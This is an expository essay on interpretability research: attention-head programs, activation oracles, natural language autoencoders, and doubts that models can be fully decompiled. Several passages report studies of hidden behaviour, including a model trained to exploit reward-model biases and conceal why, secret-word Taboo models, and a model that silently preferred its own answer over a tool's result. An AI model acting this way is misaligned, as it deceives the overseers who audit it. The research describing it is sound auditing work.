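To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues ran each model with some heads' attention matrices replaced by the programs' output, starting with the heads the programs fit best. This test is harder to pass than matching attention patterns, because the rest of the model has to work with the output. Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons one at a time, but here many programs run together, so their errors can build up.

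Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a 16% rise means the probability of the right token typically falls by about 14%. This test used the same kind of stories that the programs came from. On six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and everyday reasoning, replacing 30–40% of the heads caused no significant loss.

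The better the overlap score between a head and its program, the less perplexity tended to rise after the replacement, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. When Hayes and colleagues replaced just 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a poor substitute, a simple positional pattern, perplexity rose by more than 1,000%.

That last comparison shows that not just any pattern will work, but it may make the programs look better than they are. A head that attends to the wrong tokens copies irrelevant information into the residual stream, which can be worse than copying nothing. It is therefore more useful to compare replacing the head with deleting it. If deleting a head raises the loss by 0.10 and replacing it with a program raises it by 0.02, the program has preserved most of what the head contributes. If deleting the head hardly changes the loss, a successful replacement is almost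 no evidence that the program matches the head.

### Heads that look at the first token

Many heads may be of this second kind. Hayes and colleagues found that programs attending mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and that a few recurring programs account for most of the heads in Llama-3B.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, explain how a head can attend to the first token and do almost nothing. A head's attention has to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. What the head copies from the first token, often just a marker for the start of the text, can be close to zero, so attending to it changes the stream very little. They argue that this helps keep information from different tokens from mixing too much.

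They describe one head in Google's Gemma 7B that works like an if-else statement:

```
if the previous token is an apostrophe:
    look at the apostrophe
else:
    look at the first token
```

If apostrophes trigger this head on one token in 20, a program that always attends to the first token would put 95% of the attention in the right place and score 0.95/1.05, or about 90%. But it would miss the response to apostrophes, which is the only thing the head does. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many heads in their first-token group occasionally do something else. Some of the programs may capture these exceptions, but doing so raises the overlap score only slightly.

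Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attended most to the first token. At a pruning ratio of 25% in Llama-3.1-8B, scores fell by only one to three percentage points on the three benchmarks that Hayes and colleagues also used. Stable benchmark scores after a program replaces a head are therefore weak evidence that the program has captured what the head does. Hayes and colleagues say the small improvements they saw when they replaced few heads may be similar to the effect of pruning.

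The perplexity results are more favourable to the programs. The same deletions raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6 (167%), and deleting at the same ratio in Gemma-3-12B raised it by 34%. Both increases are well above the 16% for programs. The comparison is rough, because the models and texts differ and the programs had the advantage of familiar stories. But it suggests that at least some programs preserve information that deletion would destroy.

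Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to think so in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues also studied, they could switch off only about 8% of the heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 1% of the original. That is far below 30–40%, though MMLU may be more sensitive than the six benchmarks. They also found that attention to the first token is an unreliable sign that a head is inactive. In OLMo-2-7B, they could switch off only 0.4% of the heads when choosing them by first-token attention, but 8.3% when choosing them by the size of the head's output.

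Hayes and colleagues did not compare their programs with constant attention matrices, which would show how much the programs gain from using the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced half the attention matrices in several older models with constant ones, averaged over many inputs, with little or no loss on six tasks. A constant matrix is the same for every text, so a program needs to beat it before anyone can credit the program's rules about punctuation or grammar. The comparison might favour the programs in recent models, since Hassid and colleagues found that better models lost more from constant attention.

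Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the programs are good enough to replace many heads' attention patterns, some of which matter.

### Why the fit rises with model size

The average overlap rises from 69% in GPT-2 to 79% in Llama-3B. If this continued, attention would become easier to explain as models grew, whereas the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that when a model has more heads, each one can do a narrower task, which is easier to write as code.

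Another possibility is that a larger share of heads attend mostly to the first token in larger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that put more than 80% of their attention on it on average. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In the largest model, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt went to the first token. By the formula above, a program that puts all its attention on the first token would have an average overlap of about 67% or more there, even though nothing in it is specific to any one head.

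This explanation is also unproven for the models Hayes and colleagues studied, which all have fewer than 8 billion parameters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attention behaviour in the Qwen2.5 family changed little between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three models in the table also come from different developers and differ in more than size.

Part of the rise could come from how Hayes and colleagues chose the programs. They describe picking each head's best match from all the programs written for the same model, 144 for GPT-2 and 704 for TinyLlama. Having more programs to choose from makes a good match more likely by chance. This can't explain why Llama-3B scores higher than TinyLlama, however, because Llama-3B has slightly fewer programs. In their appendix, Hayes and colleagues also call Llama-3B's fits "generally moderate" and contrast them with GPT-2's high-confidence matches,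 which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's average being ten points higher than GPT-2's.

### Programs written for other heads

The published averages use the best program in the library for each head, and in many cases Claude had written that program for a different head. The programs Claude wrote for the heads themselves scored lower on average.

It can help if one program fits 50 heads, because a reader then has one function to learn instead of 50. Someone decompiling a network would want a short list of reusable functions. MIPS also found its formulas by search, and that did not make them worse.

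But it also means that Claude often failed to describe the head it was examining, even after a revision, and that selecting programs by score made up for this. In those cases, the winning program was written to describe a different head. It may be accurate for both heads, or they may only share a tendency to attend to the first token. The overlap score can't distinguish these cases when the shared tendency accounts for most of the attention. Running both heads on texts chosen to bring out the less common behaviour would be a better test.

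Many heads have no good match. Hayes and colleagues report that for a substantial fraction of heads, the best available program scores below 40%, which means it puts less than about 57% of the attention in the right place. More capable explainer models wrote better descriptions of neurons, so a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 might also write better programs. Hayes and colleagues also propose more rounds of revision.

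### Where a head looks and what it copies

Even a perfect program would explain only which tokens a head attends to, not what it copies from them. When the program runs inside the model, the head's original weights still do the copying. A program for one of GPT-2's name-copying heads could therefore pick out "Mary" correctly, but its code wouldn't show that the head makes "Mary" more likely as the next word.

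The programs also read only the text, while a head reads the residual stream, which includes what earlier layers have added. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together, but this isn't apparent from the words it connects.

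Everything in the stream depends on the text, so a Python program could reproduce this behaviour. But it would have to repeat the earlier head's computation and encode which countries and organisations belong together. It would also bypass the earlier layers, so editing the information about Zambia inside the model would no longer affect the head. Such a program could match every attention matrix while using different steps from the model.

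Simple stories are also a narrow basis for describing a head. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour on a particular task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. One head that measures the width of a line also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Judging by the examples, it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in turn, it stopped at 1986. A program based on the examples would probably have the wrong limit, and children's stories would be unlikely to reveal the error.

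Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe both where GPT-2 small's attention heads attend and what they output. They trained sparse autoencoders on each head's output and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active. In an illustrative pair of rules, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Such exceptions are hard to find by looking at texts on which a feature is active, because they make it inactive.

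About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well, but the test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules worked less well in later layers. A full set of rules for a head is also much longer than the Python programs Claude wrote, because a head has many output features and each may need its own hundred rules. The programs are short partly because they leave out this detail.

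## Describing a model's internal state in English

Hayes and colleagues' programs take in the same text as the model, while other explainers take in the model's activations and describe them in English. These explainers are language models, and they are hard to train mainly because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Some researchers train them on questions whose answers are already known. Others score a description by whether a second model can recover the activation from it.

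### Explainers trained on known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own residual stream h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

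h_new = h + |h| × v / |v|

The training set had about a million examples, including questions about instructions given to the target model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the place the activation came from. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to play a form of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is impressive because the oracle had not been trained on activations from retrained models.

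In Taboo, the secret word appears nowhere in the text. On many other tests, an oracle can answer correctly using only what could be learned from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. Oracles can do poorly when the text is less helpful. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle asked to predict the target model's answer to an arithmetic problem made up numbers regardless of the problem. It also scored 0.55 at predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B, where chance is 0.5.

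In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. They trained the explainers to describe what activates a feature, to predict what a model outputs after one of its activations is replaced, and to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question changes the model's answer. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of removing a hint from its own prompt 83% of the time. A Llama model with the same training predicted Qwen's result 58% of the time, and Qwen without the training predicted its own 9% of the time. For replaced activations, the three figures were 64%, 54% and 5%.

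Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, so a model learns to explain itself better than another model can, even a larger one. Their results for describing Llama-3.1-8B show what this access may consist of. The first column is an AI judge's score for descriptions of single features, and the second is how well descriptions of whole activations predicted the real numbers (a correlation multiplied by 100):

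| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained translation of the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the target. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly, but it improved a lot when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the small model's activations to the large one's. So the advantage seems to come mostly from sharing an internal format with the target rather than from being the same model.

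All these explainers depend on answers that researchers can get by other means. Someone who has no idea why a model behaved strangely may not know what to ask.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that needs neither questions nor correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate an activation into English and back again, and judge the English by how much of the activation survives. (Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related method.) A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

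- The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where one token's numbers would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs. It receives neither the original text nor a question about it.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers, which is its estimate of the activation.

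Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never processed an activation from a late layer as if it were a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features it imagines a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

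The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate ĥ. The reward for a description is −|h − ĥ|², so descriptions that lead to closer estimates score higher. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to make its estimates more accurate. The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps prevent this.

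The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

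The two parts could have developed a private code, in which the words carried information other than their ordinary meaning. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Anthropic also released NLAs for several open models. Anyone can try the ones for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the website Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

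### Changing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a possible rhyme before starting the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

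They then tested whether this state affects the rhyme:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction that stands for the edit.
3. They added this direction to the real activation at the line break, with a strength α, and let the model continue: h_new = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|.

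When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some continuations were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. When a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much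 more often. The edit changed what the description implied about the reward, not which number to write. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

A stricter test is to replace the activation with the reconstruction, as Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns with the output of their programs. Replacing the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

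### Tracing a fault to its training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They looked at five such conversations, each with a different response language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

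This suggested that the model was treating the users as native speakers of those languages who were writing in English. The team suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because this confirmation didn't rely on the NLA. It is also hard to see what question to an activation oracle would have produced the same clue.

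Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether NLAs help an AI auditor find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model's strange behaviours were attempts to exploit known biases.

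Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors that could not search the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When auditors could search the documents that described the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

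The test was also easier for the NLA in two ways. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned some individual biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. Second, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. A clue could therefore have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the activation, which may not matter to an auditor but matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained.

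### How much of a description is true

The descriptions of the rhyming prompt also contained a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text. Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 break descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each against the original text. The share of claims that the text supported depended on how specific they were:

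| Type of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were close to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included a real-sounding source that the text doesn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team recommends looking for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements. But these percentages cover only claims about the text. Claims about the model, such as "the model is planning to deceive the user", are the main reason for wanting an NLA, and there is nothing to check them against.

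The open-model NLAs are less accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four that Anthropic had released and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of their claims. The descriptions were still informative, because an AI judge that read only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

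A description can be false and still be informative. In one example, a text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description lists "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the text has just revealed someone's real name, and two of them end much like the right one. The reconstructor can use this information, so training rewards descriptions like this.

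A description can also add true information without raising the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single estimate is no better than before. When activations have length 1, the lowest average error for a given description is 2 − 2|μ|, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 in both cases.

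Lek and colleagues therefore designed Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now becomes useful because it rules out candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. On three models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as informative. They also found that unsupported claims and writing faults, counted together, increased as ordinary NLAs got better at reconstruction, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

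Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which an AI judge compares the verbalizer's claims with the text, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes mainly by becoming vague, with phrases such as "likely university setting". The judge is told to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it can't check them, so this training doesn't directly reward getting them right.

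Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the best evidence that the descriptions contain information that is hard to get by questioning the model directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a prose passage. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. After the first 100 training steps, however, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a passage's period, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

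### An explainer that started from false statements

If good reconstruction doesn't require true statements, the truth in a description may come largely from Claude's summaries in the warm start. In the summer of 2026, two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. They trained one NLA normally. For another, they told Claude to identify the features a language model would use, then write something related but completely false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages.

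They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts, at the start and end of reinforcement learning:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one after training, even though 99.3% of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning made its claims only slightly more accurate, and made the normal NLA's claims much less accurate.

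Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. In a separate run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it vanished from the descriptions within 100 steps. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Because the descriptions are short, a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that could be used to tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the text can help tell them apart, so training can leave it in.

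The "false" summaries were partly true, which limits what the test can show. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Both of the main NLAs may therefore have succeeded largely because of those few correct words. Alternatively, Claude's falsehoods may have followed a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode.

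The test also used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Even the normal NLA's claims were far less accurate than those of the NLA for Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over to larger models. The smaller amount of training data probably isn't the main problem, though, because Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's own NLA for the same model were unsupported, close to the 92.4% here.

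After a reader of the results asked what would happen if the warm start used only the end of the text and no summaries, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens. It also reached an FVE of 0.67, by writing imitations of the text that often had the right tone but the wrong details. The researcher concluded that there are many ways to reconstruct an activation well, and that the score has little to do with truth or usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged that their objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Their advice to confirm every finding by another method is reasonable, but it means NLAs provide hypotheses rather than explanations.

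### A description of a state is not yet an algorithm

Even a perfectly accurate NLA would not produce an algorithm. For example, the two-line program that Arora and colleagues' experiments support finds a city's state and then that state's capital. If the city is Dallas, an NLA might report that the model is representing Texas, which is the value of one variable at one moment, on one prompt. This doesn't explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas, what it will do with Texas next, or what would happen with a different city. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into how representations combine across layers or "the algorithms a model implements".

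A description can include statements about what a state does, but the training never tests them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to identify the state. If so, the explanation about bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score. Changing the state and observing the model's output would test the explanation, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest for hidden motives and unspoken suspicions, where an independent record of the truth rarely exists.

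Researchers used both NLA descriptions and an attribution graph to study one fault in Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions quickly supplied a good hypothesis, that the model had computed the answer before using the tool and was relying on that result. The attribution graph then showed that both numbers fed into the final answer, and that the one computed earlier had more influence.

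Some descriptions look like a record of steps. Researchers tested the open NLAs on school competition problems, and in one they asked Gemma 3 27B for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), without letting it write out any working. Just before the model answered 2, the description contained the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. This is the right calculation, since 9 − (−5) is 14 and 6 − (−1) is 7. But few descriptions were this coherent, and the descriptions almost never explained wrong answers. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the verbalizer had guessed the problem and the answer from the activation and then filled in plausible steps. The real descriptions led to no better reconstructions than one could reasonably get from steps made up this way.

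An algorithm should also predict what happens when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations on this, using claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaves in a certain way. One claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes how often the model misdescribes the function. A claim counts as true if the edit shifts the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifts it by at most 15. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs and several other methods for reading activations helped no more with these predictions than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different prompt. Li and colleagues' explainers could predict the effect of removing a hint, but they had learned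 this from the results of many such removals.

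## Arguments that neither strategy will reach the largest models

Nobody has turned a production language model into a program that a person can read. Some researchers see this as normal for a young field. Others think the goal is mistaken, and that explainers and decomposition will both fall further behind as models grow. They give four main reasons: a capable model may have no short description, a correct description may be too long to read, several descriptions may fit equally well, and an AI that writes descriptions is itself a network that nobody understands.

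### A capable model may have no short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the trouble lies in the size of what needs explaining. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. The weights of today's most advanced models fill terabytes.
2. People can only work with an explanation that fits in short-term memory, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
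3. If a kilobyte captured what a model does, engineers could probably replace the model with one that is orders of magnitude smaller.
4. Nobody has managed this, so most of the weights must hold details that a short explanation leaves out.
5. Those details decide the edge cases, and edge cases are often where safety risks arise.

They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on programs that recognise pedestrians in images. If simple rules were enough, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

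The successes with small networks fit this argument fairly well. Huang and colleagues could replace a four-layer transformer with a three-line program because the transformer was far bigger than its task required. Few people think commercial language models are that oversized. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe a 2023 Google DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the neurons that handled one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons did worse, so the explanation had covered only part of what the model used.

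The premise about short-term memory is the weakest. A program that answers questions about the capitals of the 50 US states needs a table with 50 rows and one line of code to look up the answer. If it covers 50,000 towns instead, the table grows a thousandfold, but the lookup is still one line, and a reader can understand the program without memorising the table.

Bushnaq, who has also worked on parameter decomposition, makes a similar reply with a car analogy. A 17th-century scholar who saw a Toyota Corolla would want an explanation of how a combustion engine works, not a list of every plate and cable. Bushnaq wants the equivalent for GPT-4, a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without training a network. The sketch could leave out nearly all of GPT-4's knowledge and still show how talking is possible.

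Other researchers doubt that language models have an engine in this sense, and suspect that the models are large collections of small heuristics. The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that both views can be partly true. Its principle can be written in three lines (estimate the size of the sum, work out the last digit separately, combine the two), but the model carries it out with many features that each handle a few cases.

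Bushnaq's reply shows that a model can be too detailed to describe in a paragraph and still be worth explaining. But it doesn't answer the point about edge cases, because someone who knows how engines work still can't tell that a particular car has a cracked brake line.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts replies more generally that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the project is hopeless. But biologists have never produced a complete account of an animal, so the comparison is better support for partial understanding than for full decompilation.

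Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to give up most of the detail, but they would give up on recovering an algorithm too. They recommend representation engineering, which focuses on large-scale patterns, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking single molecules. Researchers find patterns across many neurons that stand for a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single parts matter less than their organisation, since models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Representation engineering can change what a model does, but it doesn't produce anything like source code.

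In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory that deliberately leaves out detail, since a map showing every detail of the world would be as big as the world. The theory would mainly describe training, through overall quantities such as how performance improves with size. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Even if they succeed, their theory would not explain what a particular model does with a particular prompt.

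### A correct program may be too long to read

Suppose someone did write out a model with 100 billion weights as a correct program, using one line for every thousand weights. The program would be 100 million lines long. A person reading ten lines a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 83 years to read it once. One line per thousand weights is optimistic, because the exact translation of a small transformer grows exponentially with its depth.

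Programmers can manage long programs because there are limits on how the parts can affect each other. If a function can't change a certain variable, programmers can skip that function when working out what happens to the variable. Nothing in training encourages such limits, and all the parts of a transformer write to the same residual stream.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. One reader replied by asking what "fully" could mean:

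- A person might be able to answer any question about the model unaided. The person would then have to hold all the detail that the model has picked up about the world, which nobody can do.
- A person might look up only the detail that a question requires. But to be sure of the answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could make it wrong, and this again takes all the detail.
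- A person might settle for an answer with good but imperfect support. The reader used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks that complications such as backup heads make it hard in practice. It is also unclear how this differs from the less ambitious research that Gao wants to improve on.

I find the second point the most damaging, because looking things up is how people normally deal with anything too big to memorise.

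An AI system, though, could read 100 million lines quickly, find the ten that matter for a question and show them to a person, who would still have to trust that it hadn't missed any others. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says some investigations are now systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, and counts this among the field's successes. Another of Gao's readers hopes that AI can automate much of the remaining work.

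ARC hopes to replace the human reader with an algorithm that turns its explanations into a number, such as a model's chance of failing. Formal proofs similarly reduce how much a person has to read. To accept Michaud and colleagues' proof that their extracted program adds any two binary numbers, a reader has to understand the claim and trust the checking tool, but not follow every step.

This reply deals with the problem of length, but someone has to decide in advance which property to calculate or prove. A person reading a readable program might notice a danger that nobody had thought to ask about, whereas a number only gives information about the property it was calculated for. ARC has also not yet obtained a good enough number for its network with 432 weights.

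### Several explanations can fit the same network

So far, the discussion has assumed that there is one correct program to find. A small example shows why there may not be. Take a network whose inputs a and b are always 0 or 1. One hidden neuron computes relu(a − b), the other computes relu(b − a), and the output is their sum:

| a | b | relu(a − b) | relu(b − a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
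| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when the inputs differ, a function that programmers call XOR. At least three programs describe how the network computes it:

```
(a and not b) or  (b and not a)
(a and not b) xor (b and not a)
max(a - b, 0) + max(b - a, 0)
```

Each program matches the output and both neurons on all four possible inputs, so they are equally faithful even by the strict standard that covers the intermediate steps. They agree because the two neurons are never on together, so the network never combines two 1s. If a researcher forced both neurons to 1, the output would be 2, which fits only the third program. But the network never reaches that state by itself, and someone who only cares about zeros and ones could reasonably prefer the first program.

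Researchers usually either start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or isolate a circuit and then interpret it. A method is identifiable if enough evidence would leave only one answer, and Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that neither of these methods is identifiable. With either method, many algorithms can match the same circuit, and many circuits can match the same algorithm.

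The ambiguity gets worse when researchers allow complicated translations between a network's activations and a program's variables, because the translation itself can perform the computation attributed to the program. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any circuit counts as an implementation of an algorithm if the translation is unrestricted.

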